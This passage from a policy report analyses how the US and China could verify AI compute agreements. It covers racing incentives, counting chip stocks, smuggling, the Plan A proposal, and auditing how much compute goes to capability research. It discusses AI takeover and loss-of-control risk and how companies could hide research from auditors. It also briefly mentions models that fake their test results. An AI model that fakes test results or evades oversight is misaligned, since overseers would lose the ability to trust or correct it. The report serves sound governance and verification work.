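| Race | 3 | 1 |

With these scores, joint restraint is the best outcome for both sides, but a government that holds back alone gets the worst outcome. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one half. Two governments that both prefer restraint may therefore still race because each doubts the other, and counting each other's chips could be enough to persuade them to hold back.

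Suppose the government thinks that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner would dominate the world. Racing is then better by one point however much it trusts its rival. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone cannot solve it. Verification can still help if the rival starts racing as soon as it detects cheating. A government caught in time then gets 1 instead of 5, so cheating against a rival that holds back stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection is above 25%.

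Much of the dispute about an AI agreement is over how to score racing alone. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project gives reasons for a low score. It does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or humans to keep control of the winner's superintelligent AI. Bessent, who sees the American lead as a defence, presumably scores racing alone higher.

### Parity, a fixed ratio or a cap on growth

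Two governments that both want restraint must still agree on how much compute each may keep. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. If the world stock were 20 million H100-equivalents, about 14 million would be in the United States and 2 million in China. The table shows how four possible rules would change these stocks over two years.

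| Rule | United States | China | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both stocks | 14 million | 2 million | 7 to 1 | 12 million |
| Fixed ratio, both stocks double | 28 million | 4 million | 7 to 1 | 24 million |
| Equal growth, 6 million new each | 20 million | 8 million | 2.5 to 1 | 12 million |
| Parity, United States waits | 14 million | 14 million | 1 to 1 | None |

A freeze and a fixed ratio both favour the United States, and a fixed ratio lets its lead grow in absolute terms. Parity favours China. A cap on growth could favour either country, depending on whether negotiators set it as a percentage or as a number of chips. If each country may add 10% a year, the ratio stays at 7 to 1, but if each may add 3 million H100-equivalents, the ratio quickly shifts in China's favour.

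China could not make that many chips itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Equal growth or parity would therefore require the United States and its partners to sell China millions of advanced chips, or American companies to stop buying them for years.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so the threat would have some force. But a government that already suspects the United States of trying to hold it back may take the threat as proof.

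The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supports the doubt that countries would accept permanent second place. It set battleship tonnage for Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Battleships were easy to count, but Japan came to resent the ratio, demanded parity, and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave.

The US government already applies a ratio to chip exports. A rule from January caps shipments of each chip model to China at 50% of the number bought for use in the United States, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, and if 85% went to American customers, China could buy up to 850,000. But the cap is a poor guide to how many chips China has. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences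 by November.

Parity might be the easiest rule for China to accept, but it needs the most accurate counting. An error of a few hundred thousand chips could change which country is ahead if their stocks are equal, but not if one leads by 7 to 1. In most of Epoch AI's sales estimates, the top of the range is twice the bottom. If estimates of each stock were that uncertain, a rival that appears to be equal could have between about 0.7 and 1.4 times the estimated stock. Declarations and inspections would have to narrow that range before either side could rely on parity.

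### How to count a stock

A count of total compute can start with the components of AI chips. Each chip needs processor circuits printed on a silicon wafer, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how analysts estimate the use of all three and compare it with the number of chips that companies seem to have sold. Suppose the world's memory factories shipped enough memory for 5 million chips, packaging plants could finish only 4.5 million, and known sales add up to 4 million. Then up to half a million chips are unaccounted for. They may be faulty, still in a warehouse, or sold secretly.

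Sales records then show where most of the chips went. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for most of the supply. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Declarations from these five would cover most AI compute, and inspectors would spend more of their time on the many smaller buyers.

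Site visits test the declarations, but one commercial audit shows that they can leave many chips unaccounted for. Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Grunewald adds that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if every chip was there, Nvidia's first audit failed to find about a third of a single customer's stock.

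Chips that report their own location would make this easier. Nvidia plans to require location checks from smaller cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says that Nvidia's tool covers 100,000 chips and that a Georgetown University research centre puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, the tool could distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shanghai, but not from one in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the water.

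Power consumption provides a rough check on total compute. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. Power can also show that a declared location is implausible. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

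The inspectors next have to convert different chips into one unit, and the choice of unit changes each country's measured share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database but measures in gigawatts and gets about 11%. Chinese chips do less work per watt, so China's share is about twice as large when measured by power. If a rule limited China's share, American negotiators would probably prefer to measure it in gigawatts, and Chinese negotiators would probably prefer H100-equivalents.

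Cumulative sales figures also include chips that have since worn out. If 5% of a batch fails each year, about 81% is left after four years. An agreement could subtract a standard amount for failures, but a state whose chips last longer would have more working chips than its official count. If it instead let owners declare which chips had broken, some would declare working ones. The MIRI draft avoids both problems by counting every chip until inspectors certify its destruction. Failures matter little while the stock is growing quickly, because most chips are new, but under a freeze they would matter more each year.

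### Smuggled chips

Smuggling moves chips from one country's count to another's without changing the world total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Indictments and press reports alone point to nearly 300,000. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

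These figures leave the present ratio of American to Chinese compute very uncertain. If 660,000 is a third of the Chinese total, the other two thirds come to about 1.3 million, and the full range for the total is about 1.6 to 2.9 million. The American share was 72% of a world total of at least 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 11 million. The American lead at the end of 2025 was thus between about 4 to 1 and 7 to 1. Negotiators would have to establish "the existing ratio" before a treaty could hold countries to it.

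Trade records help find smuggled chips because the exporting and importing countries both report each shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

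Published models provide another way to check which chips developers use. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) examines the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Training starts from random values that a chip generates, and traces of these values survive in the finished weights. In six models released since April 2026, the traces match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. Earlier models from the same companies match an older generation. This is good evidence that the developers had access to Blackwell chips, and weaker evidence that they used them for training. It does not show how many chips they had or which country the chips were in. But if China declared that its companies used no Blackwell chips, the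 weights of a single published model could cast doubt on the declaration.

### How large the stocks are

| Stock | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Date | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | About 20 million | May 2026 | Rapid growth since then |
| In the United States | 72%, or about 14 million of 20 million | October 2026 | Customs data show arrivals, not use |
| In China | About 10%, or 2 million of 20 million | October 2026 | Smuggling |
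| Owned by Chinese companies | Just over 5% of the world stock | End of 2025 | Leaves out smuggled chips |
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 | End of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024. At that rate, the stock doubles in less than eight months. If that pace has continued, the May figure was already far too low by December. If an inventory took a year to finish, the stock would be three times as large at the end of the count as at the start.

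The gap between the two countries seems to be widening. Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies' share had fallen over time, and it estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has only 7% of the computing power of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But estimates of smuggling have also risen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*, industry analysts claimed in November that up to 1.5 million banned Nvidia chips, drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, had reached China.

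### Plan A

The most detailed plan for controlling a whole compute stock is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan as a story, intended as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, describes how the two countries would take joint control of the chips. They would first tell chip companies to deliver new chips only to licensed customers, and would place auditors from both countries in the factories. They would then find the existing chips, most of which are in giant data centres, and trace the rest through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and others. Finally, they would move the chips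 to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each side could send auditors and install monitoring equipment. Alexander expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop.

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips this way. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, give a similar figure of about 99% for the AI compute in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

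AI development would continue at the whitesites. Existing companies would train the models and sell access to them, under a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together and by the same amount. Everyone could use the results. Public research would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at about the level of the best human experts, and copies of these models would work on making more capable AI safe.

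The two countries would also have to limit how fast AI expanded their economies. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be nine times what it was at the start. Under the plan, companies could use AI for such rapid growth only in special zones that all the parties monitor. Few other proposals consider that one country could outgrow another under equal AI rules by making better use of AI.

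A country that broke the agreement would risk losing the chips it wanted to use, because the other side could destroy them. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. To make this possible, each side's data centres would be placed within easy reach of the other. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, describes a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

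Alexander thinks China might accept because it shares some American fears about AI and, being behind in the race, would gain from an enforced tie. This is consistent with Goldstein and Salib's view that China would refuse second place, but they and Alexander differ on whether a tie is attractive enough by itself. For the United States, a tie means giving up a lead, so Plan A depends on an American president who would rather do that than race.

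### Objections to Plan A

Friedman objects most strongly to where the data centres would be built. Canada and Mongolia may not want to host another country's most valuable targets. Exposed data centres could also make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, so a government can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. A data centre next to a hostile border would not survive a first strike, so a government that expected to lose it might use it for a forbidden training run while it still could, or attack the rival's data centres first.

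This objection is less of a problem for the rest of the plan, because auditors could count chips and monitor their use just as well in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Without the exposed sites, the two countries would need another penalty for cheating, such as an end to chip supplies. Ending supplies would be a weaker penalty, because the cheating country would keep the chips it already had.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls the plan only half a deal because it explains at length how governments would make all use of compute visible but has no real procedure for deciding what to allow. The two countries are supposed to raise the capability ceiling together. If American experts thought the next step was safe and Chinese experts did not, a perfect count of chips would not resolve the disagreement, and the more impatient country might begin to prepare for the end of the agreement.

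Better algorithms could also make the count less useful. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, one commenter argued that researchers who are free to publish would probably find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Replies pointed out that Plan A includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, and added that limiting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If only the two governments knew of an algorithm that needed so little hardware, each could also run it in secret. Another participant proposed heavily restricting the supply of chips instead and letting algorithms improve, and thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years.

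The remaining problem is undetected chips. Alexander reports that a country training a secret military AI on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the team that wrote the plan, says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### Why a small share can be a large number

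Whether 1.5% is small depends on what the agreement is for. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and nobody can find 1.5% of them, or 300,000. If the United States and China each hide 1.5% of their own stock, the ratio between them does not change. If China has all 300,000 in addition to its known 2 million, the American lead falls from 7:1 to about 6:1. The United States is still far ahead, although China has 15% more compute than it appears to have.

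For loss of control, the number of hidden chips matters more than their share. A cluster of 300,000 is 30 times as large as the 10,000-chip site that satellites can barely detect, and the world's other 19.7 million chips would not make a dangerous model trained there any safer. The rules that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI reflect this by setting absolute limits, such as 16 H100s outside monitored sites, that do not rise with the world stock. Plan A's percentage would allow more hidden chips as the stock grows, and the table assumes that the stock triples each year.

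| Year | World stock | Hidden chips if the share stays at 1.5% | Hidden share if the number stays at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 million | 300,000 | 1.5% |
| After one year | 60 million | 900,000 | 0.5% |
| After two years | 180 million | 2.7 million | 0.17% |

The last column shows what happens if inspectors track every new chip from the factory. The falling share would increasingly reassure a government worried about a race, but it would be no improvement for one worried about loss of control.

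Plan A applies the percentage to each country. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and a secret Chinese project has about 500,000. If China held 15% of the world stock by then, 1.5% of its chips would be 450,000, which is close to the size of the secret project. Tracking 98.5% of a country's chips could therefore still leave its government with about half a million untracked chips.

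Reducing the world's stock of chips would not solve both problems either. If the two countries dismantled nine tenths of 20 million chips but another 300,000 stayed hidden, the hidden share would rise from 1.5% to about 13%. A secret project could then be larger than any legal one. A large declared stock protects against this by keeping legal projects ahead, but it also leaves far more chips for a government to seize if the agreement fails.

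### How the layers rank for a race

| Rank by relevance | Layer | What it tells a government about a race | How well another state can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute stock | How much the rival could do within months | Large sites well, smuggled and rented chips badly |
| 2 | Chip manufacture | How fast the rival's stock can grow | Best of all |
| 3 | Compute allocation | What the rival is preparing now | Only with access to data centres or company records |
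| 4 | Training runs | Whether the rival will soon have a better model | Partly, with access |
| 5 | Testing and deployment | How good the rival's models already are | Public models easily, unreleased ones hardly at all |
| 6 | Model weights | Whether the rival has stolen a model | Hardly at all |
| 7 | Use | What the rival gains from its models | Very little |

Limiting a race is the only aim for which the most relevant layers are also the easiest to observe. A rival's compute allocation is better evidence of its present plans than its total stock of compute, but allocation ranks lower because the rival can change it quickly.

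A stock count can still mislead a government about who is ahead, because two stocks with the same number of H100-equivalents may differ in quality. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but it has much more memory and runs large models faster. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that a country needs both good chips and very large numbers of them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that adding up weak chips exaggerates what they can do together, because delays and limited memory make each one much less useful than its raw speed suggests.

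Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute could make up the difference with algorithms less than two years ahead. It would have to keep those algorithms secret, or the rival could use them on its larger stock of compute. A country's stock of compute also does not predict how good its models are. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, despite the large difference in compute.

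A count of total compute also leaves out talent. A country with fewer chips but better researchers may waste less compute on failed experiments. This advantage could shrink as AI does more of the research, because a country with more chips could then run more AI systems as researchers.

Rented chips are the hardest to assign to a country. Megaspeed put Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. These chips would be assigned to Southeast Asia if counted by location, to Singapore if counted by owner, and to China if counted by user. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency was mapping these legal rentals. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in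 November.

Counting compute by user is probably the most informative method for a race, but it requires the cloud companies' customer records, and a customer can hide its identity by renting through a shell company. Chips rented abroad are less dependable than chips at home, because the host country can cut off access in a crisis. That would stop further training on them, but the customer would keep any model it had already copied home.

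## Slowing AI research by checking how compute is divided

A perfect count of a rival's chips would show how much computing it could do, but not how fast its models are improving. The pace of improvement depends heavily on how much of the compute goes to capability research, the experiments, data preparation and training that make models more capable. Two companies with a million H100-equivalents each could both obey a limit on large training runs while one uses two thirds of its compute for capability research and the other uses a fifth.

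If the aim is to slow AI research, the natural thing to check is the share of compute that goes to research. Slowing research mainly addresses loss of control, because it gives developers more time to understand each model before they build the next. It is also tied to racing, because few governments will slow their own companies unless they can see a rival's companies slowing too. It affects misuse less directly, by freeing compute for customers.

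### Why research compute became important in 2026

AI models do a growing share of AI research. IFP cites data showing that the length of software tasks they can complete doubles about every seven months. In one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

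*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this share is too high. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips, and the extra chips cause part of the acceleration. Allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half, which Tadepalli takes as an argument for limiting research compute.

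Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company halves its research compute and keeps the same researchers, progress slows by about 27%. AI systems that do research also need compute, so if they did all the work, halving the compute for both them and their experiments would slow progress by 50%. By the formula behind these estimates, a cap on research compute slows progress more as AI takes over the research.

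A limit on large training runs misses much of this research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training improvements found in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and doubts that compute caps alone would slow such innovation enough. Under a cap on total research compute, even small experiments would use up part of a company's allowance, but the company would presumably drop the least promising ones first and keep many good ideas that need little compute to test.

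### From job logs to a published figure

On 10 November 2026, Lifland proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, in which AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and outside auditors check the reports. The auditors have to establish that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. A week later, Dean and Larsen published a procedure:

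1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours. For a research job it also records the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job. For a model's answers, it records which model wrote them and whether they will go into training.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. AI classifiers and staff separate capability work from everything else. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, for example in spare machines or new ones not yet in use.
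4. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion rates, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work.
5. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

A company could use the conversion rates to hide research. Suppose it does all its research on 100,000 new chips, each worth 2.5 H100s, and everything else on older chips worth 750,000 H100s in total. Research then takes 25% of its compute. If the company counts each new chip as only 2 H100s, the reported share falls to 21%.

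Dean and Larsen illustrate the published result with two example disclosures. The percentages are illustrative and do not come from any company's records.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
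| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic counts as capability work if the company trains on it, so the capability total is 66% without pacing and 20% with pacing. In the example without pacing, other research gets about 6% of all research compute. That matches Anthropic's estimate for its own safety work in July, though "other research" and "safety work" may be defined differently.

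### How much a cap would slow research

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI at an accelerating rate) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to reach a more lasting agreement, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much progress would slow if a company cut capability research from 66% to 20% of its compute. If the amount of labour stays the same, progress continues at about 58% of its former speed. If AI does all the labour, and the labour shrinks in proportion to the compute, the speed falls to 30%. Today the effect would probably be closer to the first figure, since people still do much of the research.

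A fixed limit on the percentage of compute used for research would become less effective every month, because the companies keep adding chips. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year while Anthropic's quadruples. If compute grows as fast as spending, a company that cut its research share from 66% to 20% would return to its original amount of research compute after about 10 months at Anthropic's rate, or 13 months at OpenAI's. To keep its research compute constant, a company whose compute quadruples each year would have to reduce the share from 20% to 5% within a year. An agreement would therefore need a percentage limit that falls over time or a cap on the absolute amount of research compute.

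Anthropic has promised much less so far. In late November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI and pacing. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If dangerous AI were six model generations away, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

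Lifland points out that even a waiting period would require an auditor to make sure that no internal job was running the new model. The company could also get around the rule by doing its research with the model it sells to customers, or with a competitor's.

### Does unused progress build up?

Lifland argues that delaying only the training runs would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep finding better methods, and when a large run was approved, the company would use all of them at once, which could cause a sudden jump in capability. In the meantime, China might steal the unused methods, or they might spread in other ways.

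The size of the jump would depend on the length of the delay. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better methods. At that rate, six weeks of unused progress, the length of Anthropic's delay, would be equivalent to having only about 14% more compute. Two years of unused progress would be equivalent to having nine times as much compute, or about 3.6 times as much if a cap on research compute held progress to 58% of its usual speed.

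This calculation assumes that researchers can keep making discoveries at the usual rate without large runs. But some methods show their benefits only at large scale, and Barnett found that for innovations that used significant resources, the amount they required doubled each year. A ban on large runs would therefore slow some research by itself.

If an agreement limits the size of training runs but allows smaller ones, companies can put each improved method into the next permitted model, and capability rises gradually. Unused methods would build up most under a complete halt to training. Even then, governments could restart with small runs and watch the results, but anyone who had stolen the methods would have no reason to be so careful.

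Lifland's argument is therefore strong for a long halt but weak for a short delay. Lifland has only medium confidence in the wider case for these disclosures.

Moving compute to customers has a similar problem, except that chips accumulate instead of methods. A company that raised research's share of its compute from 20% back to 66% would have 3.3 times as much research compute within days. If its stock of chips had quadrupled while the share was held at 20%, it would have 13 times as much as at the start of that period. Customers would at least notice worse service, whereas nobody outside a company can see its unused methods.

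### Sorting safety work from capability work

Much research improves safety and capability together. A training method that stops a model from faking its test results makes the model easier to trust and better at programming. Dean and Larsen would count any work that advances capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but think the details matter little as long as no company can use the exempt categories to make large gains in capability.

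Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies redescribe their projects to avoid it, and that experts can apply without much disagreement. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They prefer to exempt some activities so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They would ignore projects that use very little compute, and would drop the exemptions for narrow safety research and product development if those caused too many disputes.

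A strict definition could reduce safety research in a way that an auditor would not see. Safety projects that also improve capabilities would have to compete for the capped 20% with projects that promise more revenue, and a company under commercial pressure might drop the safety projects first.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety should come from capability research at all. Gan's economic model divides a laboratory's compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, giving safety research some of the customers' compute, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. That is within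 one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

If Gan is right, a government worried about loss of control should pay more attention to the safety share than to the capability share. Gan's result depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which is very hard to measure. Focusing on the safety share also would not help much against a race, because a rival that reached each capability on the same date would look as threatening as before. Under either rule, a company would gain by relabelling capability research as safety research, so auditors would face the same problem of telling the two apart.

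### How misreporting would show

The most damaging lie would be about total compute. Suppose a company with OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents reported only 1.25 million, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and secretly used the other 490,000 for capability research. If it reported using 20% of its compute for capability research, the true share would be about 43%. Outside estimates like those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) are too uncertain to expose the lie, but bills from the cloud companies that rent out the chips would probably reveal it.

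Compute for serving customers is another good place to hide capability research, because it is the largest category under pacing, at 51%. If a fifth of it secretly went to capability research, the true capability share would be 30% instead of 20%. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their conversations, so auditors have no transcripts to read. A company could set up a fake customer with such a contract to hide its own research.

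The project descriptions would help auditors detect mislabelled research. Dean and Larsen would sample them in proportion to compute, so larger projects would be more likely to be chosen. If a disguised capability project used 5% of the compute in the exempt categories, a sample of 30 would include it about 79% of the time, and two samples, a month's worth, about 95% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise that the description was misleading. A less direct sign of mislabelling would be that a company reported a large cut in capability research but its models kept improving as fast as before. The company might simply have had a good idea, but the auditors would have a reason to examine it more closely.

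Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even against such a company, but no trial has tested this estimate. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% of its compute for capability research might really be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported. An audit that accurate could easily distinguish 66% from 20%, but it could not reliably enforce a 15% cap against a company at 20%.

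Under the proposal, false reports would also have legal consequences. Companies would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial reports, where misstatements have more serious consequences. Executives would then have a strong reason to check their own staff. Some errors would occur without any conspiracy, because researchers who want more chips will tend to describe their work in whatever way gets them more chips.

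Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but considers them "fairly easy to game". Leicht would eventually combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and with limits on how much progress companies may make at a time. Verifying compliance with these added measures would require tests of the models as well as records of the chips.

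### How strong is the case for pacing?

IFP examined the three claims behind the July letter from AI company employees. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research. The other two claims, that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, rest more on qualitative arguments, which IFP could not rule out. Full automation might only maintain the present rate of progress, or a shortage of data might limit progress. As of August, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in general capabilities, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend.

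IFP therefore recommends preparing now and pacing only after companies cross its thresholds. Even with pacing, AI might improve much faster than it does today. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the IFP report, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They worry that the government might regulate badly, but also that without a plan, frightened politicians would choose something cruder, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

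Lifland wants companies to begin pacing as soon as possible. Both approaches need reliable figures on how companies use their compute, so the disagreement is no reason to delay the audits. But IFP's conditional rule also needs a way to tell when a company has crossed a threshold. Chip-hours alone can't show this, because the thresholds concern risky kinds of automated research.

### From company auditors to rival states

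Lifland and colleagues suggest that the United States might start with domestic pacing and then try to extend it to other countries. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce a limit domestically, without any new technology. Between rival countries this threat is much weaker, because the government responsible for punishing a company may have told it to cheat.

Company audits would also cover too little. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and a government could run secret research on chips that belong to other companies or to its army. An international version of these checks would therefore have to start by counting all of a country's AI chips.

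The log contains what a company least wants a rival to see, including the code and data of its experiments. METR's assessment shows that such material is sensitive even when the auditor is a domestic non-profit that the company has invited in. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. An American reader who trusts METR still learns a good deal from the conclusions, but a Chinese official would have to take an American organisation's word for them. American officials would probably not accept a Chinese audit on those terms.

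Some parts of the procedure would work better than others between rival states. Once the tools are ready, network records and recomputed answers could show how much compute goes to serving an approved model. Checking whether an experiment is safety research is harder, because it requires reading the experiment. IFP describes one possible solution, an AI inspector trusted by both sides that would read the secret material, report only whether the agreement had been broken, and then have its memory wiped. But no technology for verifying AI is mature, including this one, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people work on such technology. IFP warns that without better tools, pacing AI research "could become a euphemism for pausing it".

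A cruder rule might be workable sooner. Two rival states could limit all research, whatever its purpose, and exempt only compute that inspectors can confirm is serving customers or filtering their requests. In Dean and Larsen's example with pacing, capability work takes 20% of compute and other research 11%, so the combined limit would be 31%. A state could then put the full 31% into capability research, about one and a half times what the agreement intended, but inspectors would not need to judge the purpose of any experiment.

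The two governments would still have to agree on the limit. If both devoted the same percentage of their national compute to research, the American lead of about 7 to 1 would remain. A Chinese government that mainly feared losing control of AI might accept this, since research would slow in both countries. One that mainly feared losing the race would probably demand equal amounts of research compute.

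## Setting a training-compute threshold that serves more than one aim

Much of the appeal of a training-compute threshold is that inspectors need to know only the size of each training run, whereas auditors of research compute have to judge what thousands of experiments are for. Inspectors can estimate a run's size from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Negotiators can agree on the threshold before anyone trains a model. The same threshold can apply to every company and country, so nobody has to negotiate a ratio between the United States and China.

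Arms-control treaties have used numerical limits before. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and note that a specific number prevents disputes over vaguer wording. But a bomb's yield directly measures its destructive power, while training compute is only indirect evidence of what a model can do. Scher and Thiergart say the size of a pre-training run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk. They think an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, but they studied a compute limit because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough for that.

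### What counts towards the total

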